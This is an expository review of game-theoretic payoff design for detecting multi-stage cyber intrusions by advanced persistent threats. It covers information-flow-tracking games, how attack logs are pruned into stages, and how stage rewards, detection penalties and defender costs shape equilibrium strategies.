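# Payoff design in attacker-defender games for multi-stage cyber intrusions: stage rewards, detection penalties and defender costs

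## Staged intrusions, flow tracking and the game between attacker and defender

Payoff design is the choice of numbers for what an attacker and a defender each stand to gain and lose. It matters most for intrusions that unfold over several stages. The attacker earns a reward for completing each stage and incurs a penalty if detected. The defender loses something with each completed stage, gains something from a detection, and bears a monitoring cost throughout. Solving the game yields a recommendation about where and how often to monitor. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) develops the fullest model of this kind, in which a stealthy attacker faces a defence that marks suspicious data and follows it through a computer. Sahabandu's 2023 dissertation, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats*,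 brings together that model and its successors.

### How a long intrusion runs

The attacker in these models is an advanced persistent threat, a skilled and often state-backed group that enters a chosen organisation's network and stays there unnoticed. Well-known cases include Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, and the espionage campaign Operation Aurora.

Sahabandu breaks a successful campaign into six stages. The attackers first get in by exploiting a software flaw or fooling an employee with a phishing email. They then open a channel to their own server so that they can return at will. Next, they raise their privileges until they can read what ordinary users cannot. They learn which machines are within reach and what defences are running. Then they move from machine to machine. Finally, they finish the job and clean up, perhaps by deleting the logs. If they are stealing data,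 they send it out very slowly, because a sudden burst of traffic would stand out.

*Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes a smaller real case, the StrongPity attack, which infected over 1,000 systems in Italy and other European countries in late 2016 through compromised file-transfer and archiving tools. In the paper's illustration, a finance manager uses a browser add-on to send contracts to colleagues. The attackers compromise the site that distributes the add-on, and the next update contains a backdoor. The add-on then reads files on the manager's disk and sends some of them to the attackers. It also alters certain incoming files before the browser saves them, and the damage spreads to every document that relies on those files.

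A defender who spots the bad update on the first day only has to clean a browser. A month later the contracts are gone, nobody is sure which ones, and cleaning won't bring them back. Delay also destroys evidence, because organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time (the time from entry to discovery) of 14 days in the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. By the time a defender finds intruders who have stayed that long, the logs that would show how they got in have usually been deleted.

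At the other extreme, a criminal gang that breaks in often passes its access to another gang that does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises defenders to treat minor early alerts as critical.

All this favours catching an intrusion early, but early signs are faint. Ji and colleagues call prevention or detection at the early stages of modern attacks "virtually impossible", which is why their system concentrates on reconstructing what happened. That is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, but it does explain why the defender must weigh the cost of monitoring against the losses it could prevent. More monitoring at the early stages improves the chance of catching an intrusion before it does much damage. Whether that justifies the cost depends on how much the defender would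 lose at each later stage, which dwell times in days do not measure.

### How flow tracking works

Even stealthy intruders have to move data, such as when a program reads a file, starts another program or opens a connection. Dynamic information flow tracking (flow tracking for short, also called taint analysis) follows those movements while the system runs.

*Secure Program Execution via Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Suh, Lee and colleagues, 2004), which presents an early flow-tracking design, describes a program that sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a line of text but accepts lines about four times as long. When an attacker supplies an overlong line, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory and replaces the return address, which determines the instruction the processor runs when the current function ends. A well-chosen line lets the attacker take over the program.

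Under flow tracking, the operating system tags the line as it arrives with a single bit meaning "from an untrusted source". The processor copies the tag whenever it copies or computes with the data, so the forged return address is tagged too. When the function ends, the processor finds a tagged value where an address should be and passes control to a security module, which kills the program if its policy forbids that use. The defender needs no prior knowledge of the bug. However, the memory is already corrupt when the attack is detected. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley list this delay between attack and detection among the technique's standing problems in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*.

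Moothedath and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole system, which they represent as an information flow graph, a map of the processes, files and network connections that exchanged data. Their defence has these parts:

- Tag sources are the places where data receive a tag, such as a network interface, a keyboard or a hard disk.
- Spreading rules determine what happens to tags when data mix. Typically, if a tagged flow joins a harmless one, the result carries the tag.
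- Inspection points, which the papers call traps or tag sinks, are the places where the defender stops to examine tagged flows.
- Security rules settle the verdict. In this model each rule concerns the two ends of a flow, and forbids, say, anything that began at an unknown network address from ending in the contracts folder.

A graph with N nodes has up to N² such pairs of endpoints, far too many to check at every inspection point, so the defender picks some rules for each point. If a flow breaks a rule, the defender traces the flow's tags back to the point of entry and shuts down the process that the attackers took over.

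The rules for spreading tags are harder to get right than they look, as Hough and Bell (2021) illustrate in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*. If a program computes z = x + y, then z should inherit the tags of x and y. But if the program sets q to 1 whenever y equals 8, q reveals something about y even though no data pass from y to q. A tracker that ignores such indirect flows misses real connections, but one that follows them tends to tag too much. Hough and Bell recount an earlier attempt to identify the inputs behind a software failure, in which the tool marked almost all of one program's roughly 15 million inputs as relevant. Moothedath and colleagues track only direct data flows, as most tools do, so the defence they model misses information that leaks through a program's branches.

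### Too many tags and too few

Over-tagging can arise when the defender tags too many sources, so that much legitimate data carries tags, or when the spreading rules tag data that have no real connection with a suspicious source. Both slow the machine. Sahabandu cites slowdowns of two to twenty times when a system tags every flow. *HardTaint* (2024), which presents a tracking system, starts from a common observation in the field that at such speeds developers can use the technique only for testing before release.

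Over-tagging also raises false alarms. The finance manager's browser reads many files and sends out a few. A coarse log records the reading and the sending but not which bytes went where, so every file the browser opened looks stolen. This gets worse over time because conventional tracking never removes tags. Programs that run for weeks build up dense, noisy histories. This problem is known as dependence explosion, and *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still lists it as a recurring challenge. One remedy is to remove a tag once a flow has passed every security rule, or when a computation gives the same result regardless of the tagged input.

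Harmless flows far outnumber malicious ones, so even a good inspector raises many false alarms. If inspection wrongly flags one harmless flow in a hundred, a million harmless flows produce 10,000 false alarms that someone has to read. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) observes that researchers report accuracies above 99% for graph-based detectors, while the analysts who work with alerts suffer from alert fatigue.

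Under-tagging, by contrast, lets malicious data travel without a tag, so no inspection point stops them and the defender misses the attack. This can occur even when the defender isn't trying to limit tagging. In *Mystra* (2026), a tracking tool for finding software vulnerabilities, the most common cause of a miss is an ordinary operation that splits a string into pieces, because the pieces lose their link to the tagged original.

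A sensible defender therefore tags only where attackers are likely to pass, while attackers prefer places where the defender is unlikely to look. Each must plan around what it expects the other to do, which is the kind of problem game theory addresses.

### A guarded door

A toy case illustrates the basic terms. A building has one door. Each night the defender decides whether to post a guard, who costs 4, and the attacker decides whether to try the door. If the attacker tries it when it is unguarded, the attacker gains 10 and the defender loses 15. If the attacker tries it when it is guarded, the attempt always fails, the attacker loses 30, and the defender gains 5, or 1 after paying the guard.

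| | Attacker tries the door | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | Defender +1, attacker −30 | Defender −4, attacker 0 |
| No guard | Defender −15, attacker +10 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

The defender and the attacker are the *players*, the entries in the table are their *payoffs*, and a *strategy* is a player's rule for choosing what to do. A *best reply* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player.

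No pair of fixed choices is stable in this game, because one player can always do better by switching. If the defender always posts a guard, the attacker does best to stay away. If the attacker stays away, the defender does best to remove the guard and save the 4. The attacker then does best to try the door, which makes it worth posting the guard again.

The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player chooses at random with set probabilities and judges the result by *expected payoff*, the average over all outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the defender posts a guard with probability p, an attacker who tries the door expects 10(1 − p) − 30p, which is zero when p = 1/4. If the attacker tries with probability q, the defender expects q − 4(1 − q) with a guard and −15q without one, and the two are equal when q = 1/5. At these values neither player can gain by changing strategy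 alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. The attacker expects 0 and the defender −3, and the attacker gets in on 15% of nights.

Sahabandu derives the same formulas for a single node of a computer system, past which nothing blocks the way to the target. The probability of guarding is the attacker's reward divided by the sum of the reward and the size of the penalty, here 10/40. The probability of attack is the guard's cost divided by the sum of the defender's loss and gain, here 4/20. Each player's behaviour therefore depends on the *other* player's payoffs. If the attacker's penalty doubles to 60, the attacker still attacks one night in five, but the defender guards one night in seven instead of one in four, and the defender's expected payoff stays at −3. If the guard costs more than 20, the defender never posts one and the attacker comes every night.

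Small departures matter as well. If the defender guards on only 20% of nights, the attacker expects to gain 2 from each attempt and should try every time. At 30%, the attacker should stay away, but the defender could then do even better by no longer guarding, so 30% is not an equilibrium either. It could hold only if the defender publicly committed to it and the attacker believed the commitment.

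### From the door to a staged attack

In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The door game is *general-sum* (the papers write "nonzero-sum") because the defender pays the guard's wages and the attacker gains nothing from them. Flow tracking games are general-sum for the same reason, since tracking uses the defender's memory and processing time without benefiting the attacker.

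In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least its equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the attacker does, but this guarantee does not carry over to general-sum games. If the defender guards the door on a quarter of nights, an attacker who tries it every night still expects 0 and loses nothing by doing so, but the defender's expected payoff drops from −3 to −11. Equilibria are also harder to compute in general-sum games, and for attacks with several stages Moothedath and colleagues settle for a weaker condition, the correlated equilibrium, in which the players' random choices may depend on each other.

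A real intrusion has many stages, and detection sometimes fails. A *stochastic game*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s, can represent both features. The game moves through a series of states. In each state both players act, and their actions, together with chance, determine their payoffs and the next state. Sahabandu uses stochastic games to model inspection errors, which include passing a malicious flow (a false negative) and flagging a harmless one (a false positive).

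In the game of Moothedath and colleagues, both players can see the graph, but only the attacker knows which stage the attack has reached, and only the defender knows where the tags and inspections are.

Real attackers and defenders may never reach an equilibrium. Sahabandu concedes that sudden changes in the system or in the attacker's abilities may prevent this, but argues that information flows outlast such changes, so equilibrium remains a meaningful guide. This argument is reasonable for an intruder who stays for months, but weaker for a criminal gang that needs 22 seconds.

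For every stage, the modeller sets a stage reward for the attacker and a matching stage loss for the defender, along with a detection penalty for the attacker and a detection reward for the defender if the attacker is caught there. The modeller also sets the defender's costs for tagging at each node, inspecting at each node, and using each security rule. The units are arbitrary, since multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number changes neither player's best reply, but the ratios between that player's payoffs affect the result. Solving the game should give the defender a probability for each possible measure, covering how often to tag and inspect at each node and which rules to apply. It should also predict which route a well-informed attacker would take against that defence, how far they would get, and at what point, if any, they would do better to give up.

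## Turning an attack record into stages, states and moves

The players in the flow tracking game move over a graph drawn from the log of a real machine under attack. Moothedath and colleagues took theirs from a three-day exercise organised by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. A red team (testers who play the attackers) tried to steal a company's proprietary and personal data, while RAIN, a recording system by Ji and colleagues, logged the target machine's activity.

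The game covers only the first day. A phishing message led the victim to a website carrying advertisements from a malicious server, and the attackers got in through a flaw in Firefox. They used ordinary system tools to list the running processes and gather network information. Then they wrote a malicious program to disk, which later ran and opened a backdoor that they used to send out the company's data. Moothedath and colleagues divided the day's attack into four stages: initial compromise, internal reconnaissance, foothold establishment and data exfiltration.

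### From system calls to thirty nodes

A program must make a *system call*, a request to the operating system, to read a file, start another program or send something over the network. RAIN intercepts these calls and records their arguments and results. A call that connects two nodes of the information flow graph becomes an edge between them. Ji and colleagues draw each edge from the receiver of the data back to its source, which suits an investigator working backwards. A game in which the attacker moves forward needs edges that point from source to receiver.

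The first day produced about 132,000 nodes and 2 million edges, much of it from background processes unrelated to the attack. RAIN's searches cut this down by following flows from known points. An upstream search from the attackers' site, for example, finds that Firefox sent data there, then looks for files that Firefox had read earlier, then for whatever wrote those files. A downstream search runs forward in the same way. A point-to-point search runs forward from the earlier point and backward from the later one, and keeps the paths through nodes that both searches reach. Timing also rules out some flows. If a text editor read a contract only after it had saved a report, the contract can't have leaked into that report.

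Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Game using Supervised Learning*, spell out the whole procedure:

1. Replace repeated edges between the same two nodes, in the same direction, with one edge.
2. Find every node on some path from an entry point to a target. In an attack with several stages, also find the nodes on paths from one stage's targets to the next stage's.
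3. Discard all other nodes.
4. Merge the files of a directory into a single node, which takes over their edges.
5. If the graph still contains loops, split nodes into versions so that the loops disappear but the flows remain.

For the four-stage game, the researchers traced flows from the marked targets, then merged files that shared a directory and network objects that used the same socket. This left 30 nodes, including 8 targets and one entry point, a network connection. Applying the 2020 paper's first four steps to the initial compromise alone reduces 299 nodes and 404 edges to 30 nodes and 74 edges. The reduced graph still has 21 routes from the entry point to Firefox.

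### What the pruning may discard

The pruned graph contains only what lay between the entry point and the targets of the recorded attack. Moothedath and colleagues describe the pruning as losing no relevant information, which is roughly right for that attack. But a defender wants protection against the next one, and a returning intruder could use a program that the graph leaves out because nobody ran it during the recording.

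Part of the difficulty is that papers define an edge differently. In the 2018 game, an edge is a flow that the log recorded. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* (2020), which studies the same kind of game, defines it as a flow that could pass between two components. A flow can be possible without appearing in the log, so a modeller who wants the second definition would have to add edges from knowledge of the system, such as which programs have permission to read which files.

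Merging files causes a different kind of error. In the 2020 paper's example, a price list, an address book and a ledger under the home directory become one node, so the defender can no longer tag the ledger alone. The merged graph may also contain paths that never existed. If one program wrote to the address book and another read the price list, the graph shows a path from the first program to the second, although no data passed between them. Grouping files by subdirectory would reduce the problem, but the graph would be larger and require more computation.

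Merging repeated edges has a similar effect, because it removes when the calls happened and how many there were. Without the times, an edge into a node and an edge out of it look like a route even if the outgoing flow happened first. The defender's costs depend on how much traffic passes through each node, so the modeller has to count events in the full log before pruning it.

The log can miss parts of an attack. RAIN treats remote machines as black boxes and ignores covert channels, and Ji and colleagues assume that every attack begins after recording starts. In a follow-up, *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*, Ji, Lee and colleagues note that existing flow tracking stays within a single host. A graph built from one machine's log therefore can't properly represent a stage where the intruders move to another machine.

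The exercise also supplied a log with the entry point and each stage's targets already marked, which a working defender rarely has. Without those marks, an analyst must find a starting point for the searches. RAIN relies on outside warnings (such as a notice that a download site was compromised), breaches of security policy, and comparisons between a suspect file and its original.

### The start node and the order of stages

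N is the number of nodes and M is the number of stages, here 30 and 4. An attack may have several entry points, so the modeller adds an artificial start node, s₀, with an edge to each entry point and no edges leading in. The attacker's first move is to choose an entry point. The defender cannot tag or inspect at s₀, because tagging there would mean tagging every sensitive flow.

This first choice is trivial when there is only one entry point, but *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) uses another RAIN recording whose graph has two, a command shell and the remote log-in service. The attackers in that recording had stolen credentials. The single target is the system's file of user accounts, and 13 attack paths lead to it.

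Each stage j has a set of targets, D_j, and the attacker completes the stage by reaching any one of them. The attacker must complete the stages in order, and so can be in stage 3 only after reaching a target in D₁ and then one in D₂. Sahabandu says this rule suits attacks in which the intruder has to compromise things in sequence, such as a log-in name and then a password to get into a bank account.

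The 2020 paper by Moothedath and colleagues builds the board as M copies of the graph stacked in layers. The attack starts in the first layer. When it reaches a target in D₁, it passes automatically to the same node in the second layer, and neither player makes a choice at that step. Because the layers are separate, an attack can pass through Firefox in stage 1 and again in stage 4. A later stage's target counts as an ordinary node until that stage begins, so an attacker who reaches a D₃ target during stage 1 does not complete any stage by doing so.

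### What each player can do

At every other node, the attacker either moves along an edge to a neighbour or quits, which ends the game. Sahabandu restates this so that the attacker chooses a whole path at the start, and the path visits no node twice within a stage. This changes little, because the attacker learns nothing along the way except that they haven't been caught yet.

At each node the defender makes a yes-or-no choice about tagging, inspecting, and each of N security rules, one for each possible origin of a flow. The defender therefore has 2 + N choices per node, or 32 here, where N = 30. Each choice can be randomised, so a complete defence across the 30 nodes consists of 30 × 32 = 960 probabilities.

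The players do not have the same information:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The graph | Knows | Knows |
| The current stage | Knows | Does not know |
| Tags, inspection and rules at the current node | Does not know | Knows |
| Whether a flow is malicious | Knows | Does not know |

The attacker does not know the outcome of the defender's random choices. Moothedath and colleagues take the probabilities of those choices as given when they work out the attacker's best reply. In the guarded door example, the attacker may know that a guard is there one night in four, but not whether tonight is one of those nights.

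The defender's ignorance of the stage has a larger effect on the model. A flow through Firefox looks the same to the defender whether it belongs to an intruder who has just arrived or to one who is already sending out contracts, so the defender must tag and inspect there with the same probabilities in stage 1 as in stage 4. The defender therefore can't reserve costly inspections for the stage with the highest stakes, except by placing them at nodes that the attack is likely to cross only then. The attacker's choices, by contrast, can depend on both the node and the stage.

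A defender with memory could do somewhat better. An inspection reveals the path a flow has taken, and a flow that has already passed a reconnaissance target probably belongs to a later stage. Moothedath and colleagues rule this out by allowing only *stationary* strategies, which depend only on the current state. They argue that the low-level processes that carry out these choices have little memory or computing power. Their argument is reasonable for automatic tagging, but less so for a human analyst following up an alert.

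### Counting the states

A state contains everything that the model needs to know at a given moment: the current node, the stage, the entry point through which the attack came, and the 2 + N settings at the current node. Writing |λ| for the number of entry points, the number of states is

2^(2+N) × N × M × |λ| + 1,

where the final 1 is the start. For this board that is 2³² × 30 × 4 × 1 + 1 = 515,396,075,521, or about 5 × 10¹¹.

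Nearly all of these states come from the security rules. If the settings covered only tagging and inspection, the same board would have 4 × 30 × 4 + 1 = 481 states. With the rules included, each extra node slightly more than doubles the total, and the count for the unpruned graph would have nearly 40,000 digits. Adding a stage increases the total much less, because the total grows only in proportion to M.

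To solve the game, the defender needs 960 probabilities and the attacker needs a path through a layered graph of 122 nodes (four copies of 30, the start, and a node for quitting), not a list of half a trillion states. Still, the formula shows why the researchers had to prune so heavily, and why later versions of the game describe the state more compactly.

In the 2020 game by Moothedath and colleagues, each state is a node occupied by the tagged flow, a start state, or one of three end states: the attacker quits, the defender catches the attacker, or the defender condemns a harmless flow. At each step the defender chooses at most one of the possible next nodes to inspect. A 30-node graph therefore has 34 states, and four layers of it would have 124. The game assumes that both players know the current state. In the layered version the state includes the layer, so the defender would apparently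 know the stage as well, which removes the disadvantage that the 2018 game was designed to represent.

### Where to cut the attack

System logs don't mark where a stage ends. Moothedath and colleagues chose their four stages by studying the attack, and other analysts could have divided it differently. They place reconnaissance before the foothold, while Sahabandu's general account of a campaign places it after. They also have no separate stage for raising privileges or cleaning up. An analyst could also merge reconnaissance with the initial compromise. The main reason to use few stages is that each one adds an assumption about what the attacker must do first. Computation matters less, because extra stages add little to the size of the game.

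Zhu and Rass divide an attack more sharply in *On Multi-Phase and Multi-Stage Game-Theoretic Modeling of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2018), fitting a separate game to each of three successive phases. They join the games at the transitions between phases, which they compare to milestones. Each phase can then have the kind of game that suits it, which is attractive because the parts of an intrusion can differ a great deal. Tricking an employee into opening an email has little in common with choosing a route through files and processes, and a flow graph describes the email trick poorly.

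Zhu and Rass list three benefits of their approach. It organises threats and countermeasures into a definite list of moves. It also finds optimal actions for both sides. The attacker's optimal actions are a clue to where the system is weak, though there may be more than one optimal set. Finally, it measures resilience in whatever terms a security officer prefers.

A drawback of separate games is that, to choose a strategy for each phase, the defender must either know which phase is under way or have defences that operate only in that phase. A mail filter operates in only one phase, but a tag on Firefox can operate in several. For defences like the tag, the single game of Moothedath and colleagues more accurately represents what the defender can do.

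Other models define the stages differently. Rass and Zhu describe an attack as a series of nested zero-sum games, one for each protective shell that the intruder must get through to reach a target at the centre, so the stages follow the layout of the defences instead of the attacker's timetable. In *Proactive Defense against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Huang and Zhu (2019) follow the sequence of the attack and treat each phase as a local contest whose outcome leads to the next. Wang, Liu and colleagues also follow the attack's life cycle in their multi-stage game for industrial control networks, presented in *Multi-stage game model based intrusion detection method for advanced persistent threats*.

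### Signs of a wrong cut

A modeller can catch some badly drawn stages before assigning payoffs, for example by checking that each stage has a target of value. If reaching the target neither helps the attacker nor harms the defender, a stage reward has nothing to represent. Reconnaissance is a borderline case. A list of running processes is worth little in itself, but it may make later stages possible. Moothedath and colleagues justify intermediate stages by arguing that they hold information the attacker needs for the final one.

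A path that skips a stage is a more serious problem. Suppose the graph has an edge from Firefox to the directory where the attackers wrote their malicious program. An intruder who already knows the machine could take that edge and never run the reconnaissance tools. In the game, this intruder would remain in stage 2 and earn nothing more, even after stealing every contract. The model would predict a detour through reconnaissance that a sensible attacker would not make, and the defender might put inspections there.

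A simple graph search can test whether attackers can skip a stage. To test stage 2, the modeller deletes its targets from the graph and checks whether any path still leads from a stage 1 target to a stage 3 target. If none does, attackers can't skip stage 2. If a path remains, the modeller needs another reason to believe they can't, such as needing a password that they could have learned only there.

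Two other faults are easy to find. If no path leads from one stage's targets to the next stage's, either the stages are in the wrong order or the log is missing a flow, perhaps one that went through another machine. If the same node is a target in two consecutive stages, the attacker completes the second stage as soon as it starts and collects two rewards for one step.

The usual fix is to merge the doubtful stage with a neighbour or treat its targets as ordinary nodes. If intruders can advance by either of two routes, for example stealing a password or exploiting a flaw, the targets of both routes belong in the same set, because the attacker has to reach only one target in each stage.

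## Setting stage rewards and the penalty for detection

Moothedath and colleagues write the attacker's reward for stage j as β_j^A and the defender's matching loss as β_j^D. Detection ends the game, giving the attacker a penalty α^A and the defender a reward α^D. Losses and penalties are negative numbers. The stage values vary from stage to stage, but the detection values are the same however far the attack has got.

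For the four-stage attack that RAIN recorded, they set the stage rewards at 100 for the initial compromise, 200 for reconnaissance, 500 for the foothold and 1,200 for exfiltration, with a detection penalty of 2,000. The rewards add up to the size of the penalty, though this may be a coincidence. The defender loses the same amount that the attacker gains at each stage, and gains 2,000 for a detection, so only the defender's monitoring costs keep the game from being zero-sum. The researchers chose these numbers to test whether their solution method converges, and do not explain how they arrived at them. Sahabandu reuses the numbers unchanged in 2023.

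### The break-even point of a single stage

Suppose the game has only one stage. Let R be the reward, P the size of the penalty, and d the probability that the defender detects the attacker at some point during the stage. As in the door game, an attacker who goes ahead has an expected payoff of (1 − d)R − dP, which is greater than the 0 for quitting only if d is below the break-even probability, R / (R + P).

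The attacker breaks even when the probability of detection equals the stage reward divided by the sum of the reward and the detection penalty. With a penalty of 2,000, this probability is 100/2,100, or about 4.8%, for the initial compromise and 1,200/3,200, or 37.5%, for exfiltration. An attacker with these payoffs will therefore accept a much higher risk of detection for exfiltration, which has the largest reward, than for the initial compromise.

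The probability d covers the whole stage, so the risks from light inspections can add up. An attacker who has to pass three inspection points, each with an independent 2% chance of detecting them, has a 5.9% chance of being detected during the stage. That would be enough to give the initial compromise a negative expected payoff if there were no later stages.

The ratio of reward to penalty is a strong assumption about how much risk of detection the attacker will accept. In a later game, Sahabandu uses a single reward of 500 and a penalty of 500, which describes an attacker who accepts any risk below 50%. Researchers can't tell from system logs which ratio is more realistic, because logs don't record what intruders were afraid of losing.

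### Late rewards and persistence

An intruder who completes the first stage earns 100 and also gets the chance to try for the larger rewards behind it. To see how much that chance is worth, suppose that the probability of detection is the same in every stage, and that the attacker keeps the rewards from completed stages even if detected later. (Whether they should keep them depends on how the modeller adds up the payoffs.)

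The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards. If the risk of detection is 10% per stage, an attacker about to try exfiltration expects 0.9 × 1,200 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 880. At the start of stage 3, the attacker expects 0.9 × (500 + 880) − 200 = 1,042. The same method gives 918 at the start of stage 2 and 716 at the start of the attack. The first stage alone has an expected payoff of −110, but the attacker accepts this because the expected gains from later stages outweigh it.

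Repeating the calculation for other probabilities gives the highest risk per stage at which the attacker would still go on:

| Stage about to begin | Reward | Break-even, this stage alone | Break-even, counting later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial compromise | 100 | 4.8% | 17.3% |
| 2. Reconnaissance | 200 | 9.1% | 21.7% |
| 3. Foothold | 500 | 20.0% | 28.4% |
| 4. Exfiltration | 1,200 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

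Rewards that grow towards the end therefore make an attacker more persistent the further they get. If the risk is 25% per stage, a newcomer stays away, but an intruder who has already finished reconnaissance carries on to the end because fewer risky stages remain before the largest reward. Past rewards don't affect this decision, since the attacker has them either way.

Mandiant reports handoffs in which one gang breaks in and another does the damage. The gang that takes over starts in the lower rows of the table, so a level of monitoring that would have deterred the original break-in may not deter the second gang, even if both gangs have the same payoffs.

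The order of the rewards matters as well as their total. If the same four rewards came in reverse order, an attacker facing a 10% risk per stage would complete two stages and quit, because the remaining rewards of 200 and 100 would not justify the risk. If the reward were 500 at each stage, both break-even figures would be 20% throughout, and the attacker would either not start or attempt every stage. Placing the larger rewards in later stages seems right for a group that wants to steal data. It is less convincing for a gang that breaks in and sells the access, since it earns most of its income as soon as the first stage is complete.

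### Units and changes that make no difference

The published numbers have no unit, so a modeller could read them as money, hours of work or points on a scale of harm. The two players can use different units because neither compares their own payoffs with the other's when making decisions. For example, the attacker's 1,200 could be dollars from a buyer, while the defender's 1,200 could be hours of lost work. But each player's own numbers must share a unit, so a defender who measures losses in hours must also measure monitoring in hours.

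The modeller can multiply all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without changing either player's behaviour. If every possible ending, including quitting at the outset, is worth 100 more to the attacker, the differences between endings stay the same, so the attacker behaves the same way.

Adding 100 to each stage reward changes the attacker's incentives. An attacker who completes all four stages would gain an extra 400, while one who quits before starting would gain nothing extra. The break-even risk for the first stage alone would rise from 4.8% to 9.1%. The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a penalty of 5 rank the outcomes of a single stage just as the published values do, but the first-stage break-even risk would be 17%.

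When payoffs are measured in money, the penalty for detection should sometimes be larger than the sum the attacker stands to lose. An expected payoff treats a 10% risk of losing 2,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 200, but some attackers would pay much more than 200 to avoid that risk, for instance if a conviction would end their career.

### Payment at the final target or at each stage

The simplest design rewards the attacker only for reaching the final target. Suppose exfiltration were worth the full 2,000 and the earlier stages nothing. With equal risks in every stage, the attacker would begin only if the risk per stage were below 15.9%, but after completing three stages would accept a risk of up to 50%. This design suits an operation with one purpose, such as sabotaging a particular machine, and the modeller does not have to assign values to the intermediate stages. However, the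 defender loses nothing before the final stage, so an intruder who collects every password in the company and then quits gains nothing and does no harm in the model.

Rewarding the attacker at each stage lets the model account for intrusions that stop early. Stolen passwords and network maps are useful in themselves, and the victim has to clean up even if the intruder goes no further. *FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) also lets the attacker benefit from the preliminary phases of an attack whose final aim is complete control.

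If reconnaissance is valuable only because it makes exfiltration possible, the attacker's backward calculation already includes that value, and a separate reward of 200 counts it twice. A stage reward should therefore cover only what the attacker would still have if the attack stopped there, so 200 for a list of running processes seems high. Likewise, the defender's loss at each stage should be what the company would lose if the intruder left at that point.

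Stage rewards also don't depend on how long the intruder stays. An intruder who completes the foothold earns 500 whether they stay for a day or a year, and the defender's loss is the same either way. This leaves out much of the gain for an espionage group that reads new correspondence every week.

### Lye and Wing: payment in minutes of recovery

*Game Strategies in Network Security* (Lye and Wing, 2002; journal version 2005) presents an early general-sum game that ties rewards to individual actions. The 2002 report models an attacker and an administrator on a small network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. The stochastic game has 18 states, such as "web server hacked" or "workstation data stolen", and the attacker receives an immediate reward for most actions that damage the network.

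Lye and Wing measure the attacker's rewards in minutes of the administrator's time. If it takes 10 minutes to remove a compromised account and restart the web server software, the attacker who made this necessary earns 10. They got their estimate of 10 or 15 minutes for restarting a crashed service from the network manager of a university department. Defacing the website earns the attacker 99, and cracking the main password of a server or workstation earns 50. Lye and Wing relied largely on their own judgement for most of the transition probabilities and the remaining values.

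Minutes of recovery are easy to understand, and an organisation can check them against its own records. They work less well for harm that nobody can repair. An administrator cannot undo the theft of financial data, so Lye and Wing assign its capture a very high reward, 999. Taken literally, 999 minutes is under 17 hours, but the value isn't a recovery time. They acknowledge that some losses are hard to quantify, including a marketing strategy that reaches a competitor and the loss of customer confidence after a website is defaced.

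The number 999 dominates the results. Lye and Wing compute a value for each state, which is the total payoff a player can expect from that state on, with later payoffs counting for less. The attacker's value is 210.2 when the network is running normally, 716.3 after the attacker has installed a password-stealing program on the web server, and 1,065.5 when the attacker controls the file server or workstation and is one step from the data. The administrator can use these values to see which states are most dangerous, but the ranking depends heavily on the 999, which is not based on any measurement.

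Timing also affects what the attacker does. After taking over the web server, the attacker can deface the site for an immediate 99 or install the password-stealing program, which pays 10 and may lead to the 999. In the equilibrium that Lye and Wing found, the attacker defaces the site with probability 0.33, installs the program with probability 0.10, and otherwise does nothing. They explain that the longer route gives the administrator a chance to notice and intervene.

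A weakness of the design is that it measures the attacker's gain by the defender's trouble. That may be reasonable for a vandal, who wants to cause trouble, but a spy would prefer to cause the administrator no work. The game is general-sum because the two sides' payoffs don't cancel out for some transitions, but most state values are nearly equal and opposite, such as 210.2 for the attacker and −206.8 for the administrator during normal operation. They differ more in size when the administrator's detector is running alongside the password-stealing program (148.2 and −185.4).

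### CyGym: payment for every compromised machine

In the simulator presented in *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025), the attacker's main source of reward is the machines it has compromised. Each one yields a reward at every time step, and the amount depends on the machine and on how deeply the attacker controls it. In the experiments, the attacker gains one point per machine per step, and the defender loses the same amount. The attacker can also earn extra for certain actions, such as 10 points for a compromise made through a domain controller, a server that manages log-ins across the network.

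The experiments model Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that US agencies say has been compromising critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. A reward per step suits a group that seeks long-term access. It gives the defender a reason to hurry and makes an intrusion across 50 machines worse than an intrusion on one. Stage rewards can represent this difference in scale only if the modeller adds a stage for each increase.

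The defender also earns a point for each completed job, such as a computation that an employee needs. A defender who suspects an infection can reset a machine to an earlier saved state, but this wipes out the jobs that the machine has completed since then. The defender loses 30 points if the machine has finished 30 jobs since the last save, but only two points if it has finished two. No fixed penalty for a reset would be right in both cases, so the defender's payoff depends on the whole sequence of events. In contrast, the stage losses of Moothedath and colleagues depend only on which targets the attacker reached.

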